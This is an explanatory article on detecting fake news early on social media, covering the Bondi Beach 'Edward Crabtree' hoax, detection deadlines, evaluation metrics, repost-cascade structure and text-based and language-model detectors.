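# Early detection of fake news from how it spreads and what it says, and how the detectors are tested

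## The task of judging a story before anyone has checked it

Early detection of fake news tries to use software to flag a false story on social media within minutes or hours of its first appearance, before any fact-checker has published a verdict. Most of the research uses posts from Twitter (now X) and the Chinese platform Sina Weibo, and most of it uses machine learning, in which a program learns rules from examples that people have already labelled. *Fake News Theories* (Cao, Metzger and Zafarani, 2026) divides detectors by the evidence they use. A content-only detector uses the text or images of the story. A propagation-based detector uses the accounts that share it, the replies, the timing and the shape of the spread, so it can't work until the story has begun to spread.

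### One story, from first post to fact-check

On the evening of Sunday 14 December 2025, gunmen attacked a Hanukkah event beside Bondi Beach in Sydney. A bystander, the fruit-shop owner Ahmed al-Ahmed, wrestled a gun from one of them at about 6.45pm, and video of it was circulating on X an hour later. At 9.46pm, an article from a website called The Daily appeared on X, crediting "Edward Crabtree", a fictitious 43-year-old IT professional, instead. These times come from Startup Daily's *How AI played a central role in spreading misinformation* (2025) and Indicator's *How the Crabtree conspiracy played out on X's Community Notes*.

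By about 11pm the television network 7News had named al-Ahmed and experts had called The Daily a fake. Nathan Ruser, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, explained the fabrication on X at 12.20am. Five minutes later Grok, the chatbot built into X, named Crabtree as the hero in a reply to a user. It still occasionally repeated this at 4am, hours after it had also called the story fake. *FAKE Site Said IT Professional 'Edward Crabtree' Disarmed Bondi Beach Shooter* (Schenk, 2025) debunked the story for the fact-checking organisation Lead Stories. An update on that page is stamped 22:11 UTC (9.11am on Monday in Sydney), so the first version was out within eleven and a half hours of the first known post.

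Suppose a detector had picked up the link at 9.46pm. Five minutes later, it would have had the text, the web address, the account that posted the link and perhaps a few reposts. The address was already a strong clue. Schenk found that someone had registered the domain that same day, and the German broadcaster DW found no article on the site more than 24 hours old. The text also contained mistakes, but they are less useful than they look. AAP's *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity* notes that the article has the attack starting at 2.47pm on Saturday. Net FM's *The sick trick played on the world hours after Bondi shooting* notes that it has the prime minister visiting Crabtree in hospital on Sunday morning. Because those two errors are consistent, a program with only the text would find an orderly sequence of events. To spot the mistake, it would need to know that the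 shooting took place on Sunday evening.

After an hour there would have been replies to read and accounts to examine. *Rumor Stance Classification in Online Social Networks* (2022), a survey of research on how people respond to rumours, reports that half of the comments on a rumour appear within 60 minutes and 80% within 100. But at the one-hour mark, by Indicator's approximate timing, television news was still 15 minutes from naming the real hero.

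After a day, a program could look up the answer instead of judging the story itself. Schenk's fact-check had been up for at least twelve hours, and AAP, the Australian news agency, had published its own. Volunteers were also writing corrections through Community Notes, X's system for user-written notes, which displays a note only once people who usually disagree have rated it helpful. Indicator counted 358 notes on the subject in three days.

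### Terms, and some neighbouring tasks

A *story*, the unit a detector labels, is one news item or claim circulating on social media. *Fake news* is a fabricated or false story presented as news. In test data, the term covers whatever a fact-checker or platform labelled false. A *rumour* is a claim that circulates while unverified and may turn out to be true or false. A correct guess at the Bondi hero's name at 9pm would have been a rumour, just as the Crabtree article was.

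The literature uses "rumour" loosely, and in most published results the word is best read as "story later found false". *Detection of Rumors and Their Sources in Social Networks* (2025), a survey, defines rumour detection first as assessing unverified information and then as telling rumours apart from facts. In *Call Attention to Rumors*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) use "rumour" for events drawn from fake news that the American fact-checking site Snopes had already debunked.

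The first post of a story in the data is its *source post*. A *cascade* is the source post together with all its reposts and replies, each with its time and its link to the post it answers. A *spreader* is any account that posts or reposts the story. One story can have many cascades, and researchers handle this differently. Liu and Wu (2018), in *Early Detection of Fake News on Social Media Through Propagation Path Classification*, treat each source tweet as a separate story. Chen and colleagues pool every post they can find on a topic into one "event", and their Twitter events range from 8 to 44,316 posts. Good results on one kind of unit are therefore not evidence that a detector will work on the other.

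Early detection borrows methods from several related tasks. Evidence-based fact-checking collects documents from elsewhere and tests whether they support or contradict a claim, so it depends on those documents having been published. At 9.51pm on the night of the Bondi attack, very little had been published about the hero's name. Publisher rating scores whole websites on their record, which The Daily did not have. Bot detection labels accounts as automated or human, but this doesn't establish whether a story is true, since an automated account can repost a genuine storm warning and many people will repost a hoax in good faith. Rumour-source detection, the other main subject of the 2025 survey, traces a claim back through the network to whoever started it. An early detector may well use a site's age or an account's history as a clue, but its output is a verdict on the story.

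### The task stated formally

Liu and Wu give the definition that much later work follows. Let $a$ be a story and $L(a)$ its label, 1 for fake and 0 for true. Each spreader $u_j$ has a vector $x_j$, a list of numbers describing the account, such as its follower count and its age. Put the spreaders in order of time, with the source post at time 0, and the story becomes a sequence $P(a)$ of pairs $(x_j, t)$. A *detection deadline* $T$ cuts this sequence off:

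$$P(a,T) = \langle (x_j, t) : t < T \rangle, \qquad \hat{L}(a) = f_T\big(P(a,T)\big)$$

Here $f_T$ is the detector and $\hat{L}(a)$ is its guess at the label. Nothing that happens after $T$ may enter the calculation.

The label does not depend on the deadline $T$. A fact-checker or platform assigns it later, often using evidence that did not exist at $T$, so the detector has to predict a future ruling from the data available by then. Because the labels come from these rulings, a detector can learn only from stories that someone eventually checked.

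The definition applies to any kind of data. One can replace $x_j$ with the words of each reply, or add the article's text. Liu and Wu used only account data and reported accuracies of about 85% on Twitter and 92% on Weibo five minutes into a story's spread. $T$ also need not be fixed in advance. In *Early Rumor Detection Using Neural Hawkes Process with a New Benchmark Dataset*, Zeng and Gao (2022) require the system to find its own *decision point*, the earliest moment at which its verdict is right and will not change as more posts arrive.

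### How a detector learns, and how researchers score it

*Training data* are the labelled stories the program uses to adjust its internal numbers. *Test data* are other labelled stories that the researchers hold back to test the program on examples it was not trained on.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 stories, of which 100 are fake. The detector flags 120, and 80 of those are fake. Its *accuracy*, the share of all its verdicts that are right, is 94%. Its *precision*, the share of flagged stories that are fake, is only 67%. Its *recall*, the share of the fakes that it flagged, is 80%. *F1* combines precision $p$ and recall $r$ as $2pr/(p+r)$, which gives 0.73 here and drops sharply if either of them is poor. Accuracy can be misleading, because a program that called every one of these stories true would score 90% without catching any fakes. This problem tends not to show up in the benchmarks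 because fakes are so common in them. Chen and colleagues even added events by hand to make the numbers of rumours and non-rumours equal.

Nearly all detectors since the mid-2010s are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants come from training. A few designs recur among these detectors.

- A *recurrent network* goes through a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary, which each new item modifies. It suits anything that arrives in order, such as reposts.
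- A *convolutional network* slides a small filter along the sequence and responds to local patterns. Liu and Wu's filter covers three consecutive spreaders.
- A *graph network* works on items joined by links, such as the posts in a reply tree, and repeatedly mixes each item's numbers with those of its neighbours.
- *Attention* is a way of weighting the input, so that some items count for more in the result. When Chen and colleagues looked at the weights for a rumour about a school principal who had supposedly banned the Pledge of Allegiance, words of doubt and anger had more weight than words naming the event.
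- A *large language model* is a very large network trained to predict text, which people can then instruct in ordinary language. Grok is one. A researcher can ask such a model for a verdict outright, or give it a smaller job: Cao and colleagues had one count how often an article repeats its own claims.

### What counts as early

Researchers measure earliness by the time elapsed since the source post, by the number of reposts so far, or by the share of the eventual cascade that has already happened. Papers move between these as if they were interchangeable. Take an invented cascade that starts slowly and takes off when a celebrity reposts it in the sixth hour:

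| Time since source post | Reposts so far | Share of eventual cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 12 | 1.2% |
| 30 minutes | 40 | 4% |
| 1 hour | 60 | 6% |
| 5 hours | 100 | 10% |
| 24 hours | 900 | 90% |
| 3 days | 1,000 | 100% |

For the same story, a detector with a five-minute deadline has 12 reposts to work with, while one that needs 40 reposts has to wait half an hour. A detector tested on "the first 10% of the cascade" has to wait five hours, and its makers could still describe its detection as very early.

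Nobody can compute the share while a story is still spreading, because it depends on reposts that haven't happened yet. Suppose the celebrity never sees the post and the cascade stops at 110 reposts. The first five hours are identical, but the 10% mark now falls at the eleventh repost, before the five-minute line. The share therefore works only on a finished dataset, and a working system can't use it to decide when to make a prediction.

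Both papers discussed so far measure how early detection happens by counting posts, so the time it takes depends on how fast a story spreads. Chen and colleagues tested on between 10% and 80% of each event's posts. At 10%, an average of 20.47 hours had passed since the event began. Liu and Wu's model uses a fixed number of reposts, 40 on Twitter or 30 on Weibo, and "five minutes" is about how long that many took to arrive in their data. For a story that spreads slowly, the same model would have to wait longer or use fewer reposts.

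Elapsed time has its own weakness, because it depends on which post is counted as the first. Zeng and Gao searched Twitter for older posts on stories in two standard datasets. One story, about a butterfly with translucent wings, begins in its dataset in July 2015, but they found posts from February 2013. Another, crediting the street artist Banksy with a tribute to the magazine Charlie Hebdo, begins in its dataset at midnight on 8 January. They found a post from 8.09pm on 7 January, and a reply from 11.48pm objecting that the tribute was not by Banksy. "Five minutes after the first post" can therefore mean five minutes after the first post in the dataset, not the first on Twitter.

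### The delay to beat

A detector is meant to flag a rumour before human checkers do, and its speed is most often compared with 54 hours for Snopes and 72 hours for Weibo's own rumour service, the Sina Community Management Center. Chen and colleagues give these as average reporting times and compare them with 20.47 hours for their own detector. They credit both figures to Ma, Gao and colleagues (2016), who built the datasets that Chen and colleagues used and claimed, in *Detecting rumors from microblogs with recurrent neural networks*, to detect rumours faster than the leading debunking services. The figures are therefore a decade old, and they cover only rumours that the two services checked.

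Estimates of the delay also depend heavily on how it is measured. *A Comprehensive Low and High-level Feature Analysis for Early Rumor Detection* (2017) gives an average delay of 25.49 hours for Snopes, less than half the usual figure. It counts a Snopes verdict only if it was published within 72 hours before or after the start of the event, so the average excludes longer delays and includes some negative ones. For a rumour that okra cures diabetes, Snopes published its verdict 55 hours before the start time assigned by the study's method.

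The type of story matters at least as much. *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (2015) followed 330 rumour threads from nine news events and found that most true rumours were confirmed within two hours, while false ones took about 14 hours to debunk. First Draft's *Recent research reveals false rumours really do travel faster and further* compares this with a second study that found a typical lag of about 13 hours. These times come from breaking news, where reporters are already on the scene, and the Crabtree check fits that pattern. The wait can be far longer outside breaking news. *Specious Sites* (2023) tracked narratives across unreliable websites and found that they spread for one to two months on average before a reputable fact-check, although most consisted of only 3 to 15 articles.

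In *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), posts on X got their first helpful crowd-written note after a median of 15.3 hours and a mean of 65.7. A few very late corrections can raise a mean by days, so the averages quoted above may overstate the typical delay. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) looked at about 30,000 notes on health posts and found a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote the first note, then another 7.2 hours of voting. These delay figures exclude the 87.9% of notes that never got enough votes for a verdict. According to studies reviewed in *Needs More Ratings* (2026), roughly 80% of a post's engagement has historically happened by the time a note becomes visible.

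Half of all helpful notes appear within 15.3 hours, so a deadline of 24 hours no longer looks early, though Liu and Wu report that the studies before theirs considered it so. A detector that waits that long remains useful for the many posts that never get a helpful note.

X has allowed AI systems to write notes since July 2025, which should shorten the wait for a first draft. But readers can't see a draft that has no ratings, and the number of ratings has barely grown. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that submitted notes grew by a factor of 1.59 between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%. This implies that the total number of ratings rose by only about 3%.

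## What early spreading patterns can reveal

A detector with a one-hour deadline can count the reposts, time them and, if the data allow, trace who reposted from whom. The main reason to expect these signals to help is that studies of finished cascades have found clear differences between true and false stories. But most of those differences reflect the cascades' final size, which is unknown in the first hour.

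### Measuring a cascade

Researchers usually draw a cascade as a tree, with the source post at the root and a line joining each repost to the post that prompted it. They describe the tree with a few measures.

- *Size* is the number of posts in the tree, including the source post.
- *Depth* is the number of steps from the source post to the most distant repost.
- *Breadth* is the number of posts at a given depth. Papers usually report the maximum, which is the breadth of the widest level.
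- *Speed* is how long the cascade takes to reach a given size or depth.
- *Structural virality* is the mean distance between pairs of posts, counted in steps along the tree. It is low when one post reaches everyone directly and high when the story passes through many hands.

For a tree $T$ of $n$ posts, with $d_{ij}$ the number of steps between posts $i$ and $j$, structural virality is

$$v(T) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d_{ij}$$

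Two cascades of five posts can differ in the mean number of steps between posts. In a star, four accounts all repost the source. Of the ten pairs of posts, four are one step apart and six are two steps apart, which gives a total of 16 steps and a mean of 1.6. In a chain, each account reposts from the one before. Four pairs are one step apart, three are two steps apart, two are three steps apart and one is four steps apart, which gives a total of 20 steps and a mean of 2.

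| | Star | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 5 | 5 |
| Depth | 1 | 4 |
| Maximum breadth | 4 | 1 |
| Structural virality | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Speed is missing from the table because it depends on when the posts were made, and either tree could form in a minute or a month. The two virality scores are quite close, even though these are the most different trees five posts can make. With 100 posts, the star scores 1.98 and the chain about 33.7, so structural virality separates large cascades much better than small ones.

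The links in these trees are mostly guesses. Twitter and several similar platforms attribute every repost to the original poster, so in the raw data every cascade is a star. Researchers infer the real paths from the timing of the reposts and from follower data. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, rebuilt 28,062 Twitter cascades under nine different settings and compared the results with an earlier reconstruction. For cascades of more than about 100 posts, two versions of the same cascade shared less than a fifth of all the links found in either one. Assuming that people repost whatever arrived most recently produced deeper trees, and assuming that they repost from accounts with many followers produced broader ones. Nobody can check which version is right because the platforms don't publish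 the true paths, so a published depth is an estimate.

### True and false stories on Twitter

The best-known comparison is by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*. They began with the verdicts of six fact-checking websites, which agreed on 95% to 98% of stories. They then looked for English-language replies on Twitter that linked to one of these sites, identified the tweet each reply answered, and collected all its retweets. This gave them about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017, involving some 3 million people.

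False stories spread further than true ones on every measure. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. ("Reached" means retweeted, since the data don't show who only read a story.) Some false cascades were 19 steps deep, while no true cascade went deeper than 10. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people, and about 20 times as long to reach a depth of 10.

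The people who spread false stories had fewer followers on average and had joined Twitter more recently, so well-connected accounts did not explain why false stories were retweeted more. After allowing for such differences in the original poster, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that a false story was 70% more likely to be retweeted than a true one. Bots didn't explain the difference either, as the results were much the same with and without them.

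Fact-checkers may choose unusual stories, so three students labelled a second sample of 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had examined. The students agreed on 90% of them, and the differences between true and false cascades were nearly identical to those in the first sample.

These are differences between groups, however, and a detector has to judge one story at a time. For each measure in the second sample, the study gives a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative curves of the two groups. For depth it is 0.139. If a detector flags every cascade deeper than some threshold, the share of false cascades it catches can exceed the share of true ones it wrongly flags by at most 13.9 percentage points, whatever the threshold. On a test with equal numbers of each, that limits its accuracy to 57%, compared with 50% for guessing at random. The statistic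 for structural virality is 0.066, which limits accuracy to about 53%. Both limits apply to finished cascades, with every retweet included.

Most cascades also have no spreading pattern to analyze. DeVerna and colleagues found that 84,221 of the roughly 126,000 had no retweets. The striking figures about depth and reach come from a small minority that grew large.

### Comparing cascades of the same size

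Depth, breadth and structural virality all tend to rise with cascade size, so a group with more large cascades will look deeper and broader even if it differs in no other way. For example, small cascades might have an average depth of 2 and large ones 8, whether the story is true or false. If 20% of false cascades are large and only 5% of true ones are, the average depth is 3.2 for false stories and 2.3 for true ones. This difference comes entirely from the mix of sizes, since true and false cascades of the same size have the same average depth.

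In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) reanalysed Vosoughi and colleagues' Twitter data by comparing true and false news cascades of equal size. The differences in shape almost entirely disappeared. The method can detect such differences where they exist, since cascades of videos, images, news and petitions still differed in shape after they were matched on size. The main difference between true and false cascades was therefore their size, which Juul and Ugander attribute mainly to infectiousness, meaning how likely each person is to pass the story on.

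Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?* gives the example of a false story and a true one that each reached 100 people. The false story was more likely to reach that many, but the two cascades would not look noticeably different. Ugander concludes that a platform that slowed long chains or restrained accounts with huge followings would slow true and false news equally.

This is a problem for a detector that uses a fixed number of posts, such as Liu and Wu's, which uses the first 40 reposts on Twitter. Every cascade it analyzes is the same size, so it can't use size, the one remaining difference. But Juul and Ugander compared finished cascades, and the first 40 posts of a huge cascade might not resemble a complete cascade of 40. Their result doesn't rule out an early difference in shape, but it removes the main evidence for expecting one.

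A detector that waits for a fixed time has a slight advantage, since a more infectious story should have more reposts after an hour. But infectiousness is hard to infer from a repost count. Suppose 1,000 people see a true post and 1% of them repost it, which gives 10 reposts. A false post that is 70% more likely to be reposted would get 17, but so would a true post that 1,700 people saw. The detector would need data on how many people had seen each post, and even then chance would often move such small counts by three or four in either direction. Some true stories are also interesting enough to be reposted as often as false ones.

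### Richer descriptions of shape

True and false cascades might still differ in ways that depth and breadth are too crude to capture. In *A Kernel of Truth*, Rosenfeld, Szanto and Parkes (2020) looked for such differences in the same Twitter data. They removed the text, times and account identities, and kept only cascades with at least 600 accounts. They also split the training and test data so that no story appeared in both.

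Their method, the Weisfeiler–Lehman kernel, counts small patterns in the tree. Each account starts with a tag, and in each round it gets a new one that encodes its old tag and its neighbours' tags. After two rounds, the tag describes the part of the tree within two steps of the account. The program then counts how often each tag occurs in the tree, much as a simple text classifier counts words, and a standard classifier learns from the counts.

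True stories are rare in this data, so guessing without any information gives an F1 score of at most 0.16. Depth, breadth, structural virality and other hand-made measures scored about the same, even when the researchers combined 32 of them. Counting patterns raised the score to 0.27 when the starting tags came only from the cascade itself, and to 0.77 when each user's tag instead recorded roughly how many accounts they followed.

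Most of that 0.77 doesn't come from the diffusion pattern, although the paper's subtitle describes determining veracity "by diffusion pattern alone". With no rounds, the program only counts how many accounts fall into each band of the "following" figure and has no information about who reposted from whom, but it still scores 0.68. The arrangement of the accounts adds the remaining 0.09, so the result is mainly evidence about who takes part in a cascade. Detectors built on the profiles of early spreaders use that kind of evidence directly.

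Rosenfeld and colleagues also cut the cascades off early. After 24 hours, with 57% of the accounts present, their best model reached about 89% of its score on complete cascades. After one hour, with 17% present, it still did better than the hand-made measures did on complete cascades. This was not a realistic test of early detection, because they had selected only cascades that eventually reached 600 accounts, which no one could have done after one hour. Even 17% of such a cascade is over 100 accounts on average, while only 4% of cascades in the full dataset reached 25 accounts. The researchers say they were testing a hypothesis, not building a fake news detector.

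### What a graph spectrum adds

In *Spectral Analysis of Fake News Propagation*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) tried another way to capture the whole tree at once. They write the tree as a matrix, a square table with one row and one column for each post. In the version known as the Laplacian, each diagonal entry is the number of links a post has, an entry of −1 marks two linked posts, and every other entry is 0. Multiplying certain lists of numbers by this matrix only scales them by a constant. These constants are the matrix's *eigenvalues*, and the full set is the tree's *spectrum*.

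The five-post star has the eigenvalues 0, 1, 1, 1 and 5. The five-post chain has 0, 0.38, 1.38, 2.62 and 3.62. The second-smallest value measures how well the tree holds together. It is lower for the chain because one cut in the middle splits the chain nearly in half, whereas one cut in the star only frees a single post. Structural virality can also be calculated exactly from the nonzero eigenvalues $\mu_i$:

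$$v(T) = \frac{2}{n-1} \sum_i \frac{1}{\mu_i}$$

For the star this is $\tfrac{2}{4}(1 + 1 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{5}) = 1.6$, the same as counting steps by hand.

A tree has as many eigenvalues as posts, but a simple classifier needs the same number of inputs for every story. Cai and Zafarani therefore use the eigenvalues to calculate 35 quantities for each tree, most of which set upper or lower limits on one of its properties. They sort these quantities into five groups: how much the tree branches, how large it is, how hard it is to split, how far it stretches, and how quickly a random walk along its links would spread through it.

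The spectrum can distinguish trees that the usual measures can't. The paper gives two trees of nine posts with the same depth, maximum breadth and structural virality (2.83). Their second-smallest eigenvalues differ (0.166 and 0.198) because one tree is more lopsided than the other.

It is less clear that this helps to find false stories. Cai and Zafarani tested the method on Weibo22, which has 2,761 cascades from Sina Weibo between 2019 and 2022, more than half about events related to COVID-19. They also used 766 cascades from Twitter16, an older benchmark with four labels (true, false, unverified and non-rumour). Every method in the table used only the cascade's structure. The second row is calculated from the number of stories with each label.

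| Accuracy | Weibo22 (two labels) | Twitter16 (four labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 47.9% | 23.0% |
| Always giving the commonest label | 54.8% | 26.8% |
| Graph network | 48.9% | 27.4% |
| Hand-made measures | 59.7% | 33.0% |
| Spectral quantities | 59.4% | 33.6% |

The spectral quantities do about as well as the hand-made measures, and on Weibo22 both score less than five points higher than labeling every story false would. The study tested the method only on whole cascades, not on their first minutes or hours.

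The method also allows a more systematic look at the trees. In small Weibo cascades, the eigenvalue that reflects highly connected hubs was usually larger for fake stories, while in large cascades it was larger for real ones. Cai and Zafarani conclude that one can't say fake news spreads more broadly without taking cascade size into account, which fits what Juul and Ugander found. When Cai and Zafarani altered a tree one post at a time to make it broader, the classifier's estimate of how likely the story was to be fake rose and fell with no steady trend. A classifier that is right 59% of the time provides weak evidence about real fake news, but the experiment does suggest that the classifier doesn't use a simple rule about breadth.

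### Which signals work at which stage

Kwon, Cha and Jung (2017), in *Rumor Detection over Varying Time Windows*, compared the structure of the spread with other kinds of evidence over time. They selected 111 events from a nearly complete record of Twitter from 2006 to 2009. Sixty were rumours from two debunking websites, and 51 were notable events from the news media. They trained classifiers on the first 3, 7, 14, 28 and 56 days of each event, using one type of feature at a time.

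| Type of feature | Examples | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Numbers of followers, friends and tweets | 0.76 at 3 days, then lower |
| Language | Words of doubt, negation or guessing | 0.80 to 0.86 throughout |
| Network | Density, isolated users, direction of flow | Close to guessing at first, later up to 0.79 |
| Timing | Size and regularity of bursts of attention | 0.88 at 56 days, poor in shorter windows |

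Timing features are the clearest example of why some signals take so long to become useful. Tweets about news events typically had one big spike and then faded, while rumours kept coming back, and a program can't detect that difference until the rumour returns. In every time window except the longest, language features alone did better than all the features combined, because the network and timing features added mostly noise.

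Kwon and colleagues treat three days as early, but most of the helpful notes on X now appear sooner. Their results therefore don't show what works in the first hour, though network features that were close to useless after three days are unlikely to be any better after one hour. The test was also small, and it compared rumours with major news events. Some of the difference in users may arise because news organisations with huge followings help spread major news.

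*A Comprehensive Low and High-level Feature Analysis for Early Rumor Detection* is less positive about user features. In its analysis, both these and propagation features become effective later, and the text of the tweets is almost the only reliable clue early on.

### Why structure comes late

This is partly because a detector that looks at only a handful of posts has very few shapes to tell apart. The first repost can only come from the source post, so every two-post cascade has the same shape. Three posts can form two shapes, four posts can form four, and five posts can form nine.

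In practice, most young cascades are close to being stars, in which every repost comes directly from the original post. The first people to see a story are usually followers of the account that posted it, and most of those who share it repost the source directly and without comment. A longer chain forms only if someone sees a repost and shares it, and someone else then does the same with theirs. *How did Ebola information spread on twitter?* (2019) uses a measure called *cascade scale*, which is the share of all retweets that come directly from the original tweet. In a star it is 100%. Two stars of the same size have the same depth, breadth, structural virality and spectrum, so a detector can't use their shape to tell a true story from a false one.

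Experiments by Rosenfeld and colleagues support the same conclusion. When they cut their repost trees off at different depths, detection improved most when they added the second level, the reposts of reposts. With only the first level, every tree has the same star shape, because every repost connects directly to the source post. The posts at the ends of the branches appeared on average 11 days after the source post, too late to help with early detection.

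Many cascades never develop much structure. The median cascade has 20 posts in Weibo22 and 14 in the Twitter16 data, and Cai and Zafarani describe the spread in Weibo22 as relatively star-like even when it is complete. A detector outside the platform would also have to guess the repost tree before measuring it, because the live data attribute every repost to the source.

False cascades also lasted longer in the data of Vosoughi and colleagues, averaging 149.6 hours against 71.6 for true ones, according to *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors* (Pröllochs, Bär and Feuerriegel, 2021). This difference appears too late for early detection, because a story that will last three days and one that will last six are both still spreading after an hour.

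## What the text and the first replies can reveal

In the first minutes, a story has too few reposts and replies to show much about how it spreads, so a detector depends mainly on the text. But a detector that uses only the text can't check whether the event described took place. It can only estimate how often similar articles in its training data were fake.

### What wording can and can't show

In the summer of 2016, a gunman opened fire near a Munich shopping centre. *On Early-stage Debunking Rumors on Twitter* (Nguyen, Li and Niederée, 2017) describes a neural network trained to label single tweets as news or rumour, and examines how it labelled tweets from that evening. Thirty-nine minutes after the shooting began, someone tweeted that there was a shooter in a Munich shopping centre, swore, and added that the world had gone mad. The network labelled the tweet a rumour, although it was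 true. A false claim that there were three gunmen also spread quickly. The two claims differ mainly in the number of gunmen, so their tone does not show which one is true.

Calm wording can mislead a program too. In *Bad Actor, Good Advisor*, Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2024) give the example of a made-up Chinese post that reads like an official notice and reports that the 18th National Congress had approved marriage from the age of 18. GPT-3.5, the language model behind early versions of ChatGPT, judged the post real and gave the false reason that Chinese law already allowed marriage at 18.

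Some fakes are easier to detect. In the same study, GPT-3.5 correctly identified two fake posts. One urged everyone to stop buying cherries because nearly all of them had maggots, and GPT-3.5 cited its urgent tone. The other described an official with nine properties and six wives who had pocketed the welfare payments of 509 people, which GPT-3.5 described as too outrageous to be likely. But real news is often about unlikely events too, such as a fruit-shop owner wrestling a gun from an attacker at Bondi.

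Theories from psychology and communication research predict that fake news will be more negative, more repetitive and vaguer than real news, use simpler language and cite less evidence. Cao and colleagues collected these theories, turned ten of the predictions into measurements and tested them on a dataset called ReCOVery. They measured performance by *AUC*, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake story as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. A detector using all ten measurements reached 0.79.

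A much cruder method, which weights each word in the article by how often it appears there and how rare it is elsewhere, reached 0.96. Cao and colleagues don't name the dataset beside that figure, so the size of the gap is uncertain. They suggest that the method picks up words, topics and names specific to the dataset. For example, if most of the training stories about a celebrity are false, the method will treat the celebrity's name as evidence of falsehood, even in a true story.

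The publisher's name can have the same effect. When Cao and colleagues included it as a feature, it accounted for 46% of the total measured feature importance on ReCOVery and 97% on GossipCop, a dataset of celebrity news. A detector like this mostly recognises websites, so it would have had no record for a new site such as The Daily. The other clues don't carry over well between datasets either. The feature importance rankings on two of the datasets had a correlation of only 0.17.

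### From hand-picked features to language models

The first detectors used features that researchers chose by hand. Nguyen and colleagues took many of theirs from *Information Credibility on Twitter* (2011), by Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete. These include a tweet's length, share of capital letters, question marks, smileys, and counts of positive and negative words. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the 2011 paper measured whether people trusted a tweet, not whether it was true.

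Zhou, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Fake News Early Detection*, designed a more systematic set of features for stories that a news site has published but nobody has shared yet. They describe each article at four levels: words, grammar, meaning and the way its parts fit together. They chose the features using theories from social and forensic psychology. A verdict is easier to explain because a person can see which features led to it. They also looked at how fake news relates to clickbait.

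Networks that learn their own features from the words usually do better than classifiers that use hand-made features. Nguyen and colleagues compared the two approaches on 72,452 tweets from 90 rumours and 90 news events. The best classifier with 27 hand-made features got 65% of single tweets right, while a network that combined convolutional and recurrent layers got 81%. Some of this lead may come from the data. Most of the news events date from four weeks in autumn 2012 and the rumours don't, so a network that uses every word can learn to recognise news by what people were talking about that month.

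Since about 2019, most content-only detectors have started from a *pre-trained* language model such as BERT, which has already been trained to predict missing words in a large body of ordinary text, including Wikipedia. Researchers then *fine-tune* the model by training it further on labelled stories so that it can classify new ones. BERT is tiny by current standards, so it needs little enough computing power to run on every post.

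### Language models as judges and advisers

A large language model can classify a story as fake or true without fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with a BERT model fine-tuned on earlier stories, testing both on later ones. The stories were Chinese posts from Weibo21 and English articles from GossipCop. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for fake and true stories.

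| Method | Weibo21 | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, asked for a verdict | 0.676 | 0.568 |
| GPT-3.5, asked to reason first | 0.677 | 0.666 |
| GPT-3.5, shown four labelled examples | 0.725 | 0.697 |
| GPT-3.5, shown examples with reasoning | 0.681 | 0.702 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.753 | 0.765 |
| BERT with GPT-3.5's analyses simply added | 0.767 | 0.777 |
| ARG | 0.784 | 0.790 |
| ARG-D, which doesn't need GPT-3.5 when in use | 0.771 | 0.778 |

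GPT-3.5 did worse than BERT in every version. Its best result on GossipCop corresponds to an accuracy of 81.3%. The test set has 1,024 true stories and 234 fake ones, so a program that labeled every story true would have scored 81.4%.

Its explanations were more useful than its verdicts. Hu and colleagues sorted 1,000 of them by the kind of argument they made. Most discussed the wording or whether the story was plausible, and about a fifth relied on facts that GPT-3.5 remembered. The verdicts that came with remembered facts were the least reliable, with a macro F1 of about 0.63 in both languages. So Hu and colleagues dropped the factual arguments and built a system, ARG (adaptive rationale guidance), in which GPT-3.5 advises a small classifier:

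1. GPT-3.5 writes two analyses of the story, one about its wording and one about its plausibility.
2. One BERT network turns the story into numbers and another does the same for the analyses. Attention layers then match the parts of each analysis to the parts of the story they bear on.
3. The system estimates how useful each analysis is and gives it a weight. During training, an analysis counts as useful if it led GPT-3.5 to the right verdict.
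4. The system combines the weighted analyses with its own reading of the story and gives a verdict.

In one example, a post offered detailed photos of a Chinese athlete's tendon surgery. GPT-3.5 classified it as real when asked directly. But its analyses included the points that photos of real operations rarely become public and that the post's language was emotional. Using these analyses, the small model correctly labelled the post fake.

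The improvement over BERT alone is about three points in both languages, and simply adding the analyses gives more than a third of it. Further improvement is possible, since always picking whichever of BERT and two GPT-3.5 judges was right about a story would give scores of 0.908 and 0.878. But it is hard to know which one to trust, and a majority vote among the three did worse than BERT alone.

Asking a large model about every post is slow and expensive, so Hu and colleagues also trained ARG-D to imitate ARG's internal numbers from the story alone. ARG-D kept more than half of the gain. Sending the full system only the 23% of stories where ARG-D's confidence was lowest gave the same score as sending all of them. *FACTGUARD*, by He, Zhang and colleagues, takes a similar approach and also provides a small version for new stories that need a quick answer.

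In *Ahead of the Spread* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), ARG's lead over BERT on the much larger GossipCop dataset was 2.4 points, close to what Hu and colleagues found. The lead was wider on PolitiFact, a dataset of political news, where ARG got 92.6% of stories right and BERT got 80.1%. But the PolitiFact test set has only about 150 stories, and Gu and colleagues fine-tuned only the last two layers of BERT.

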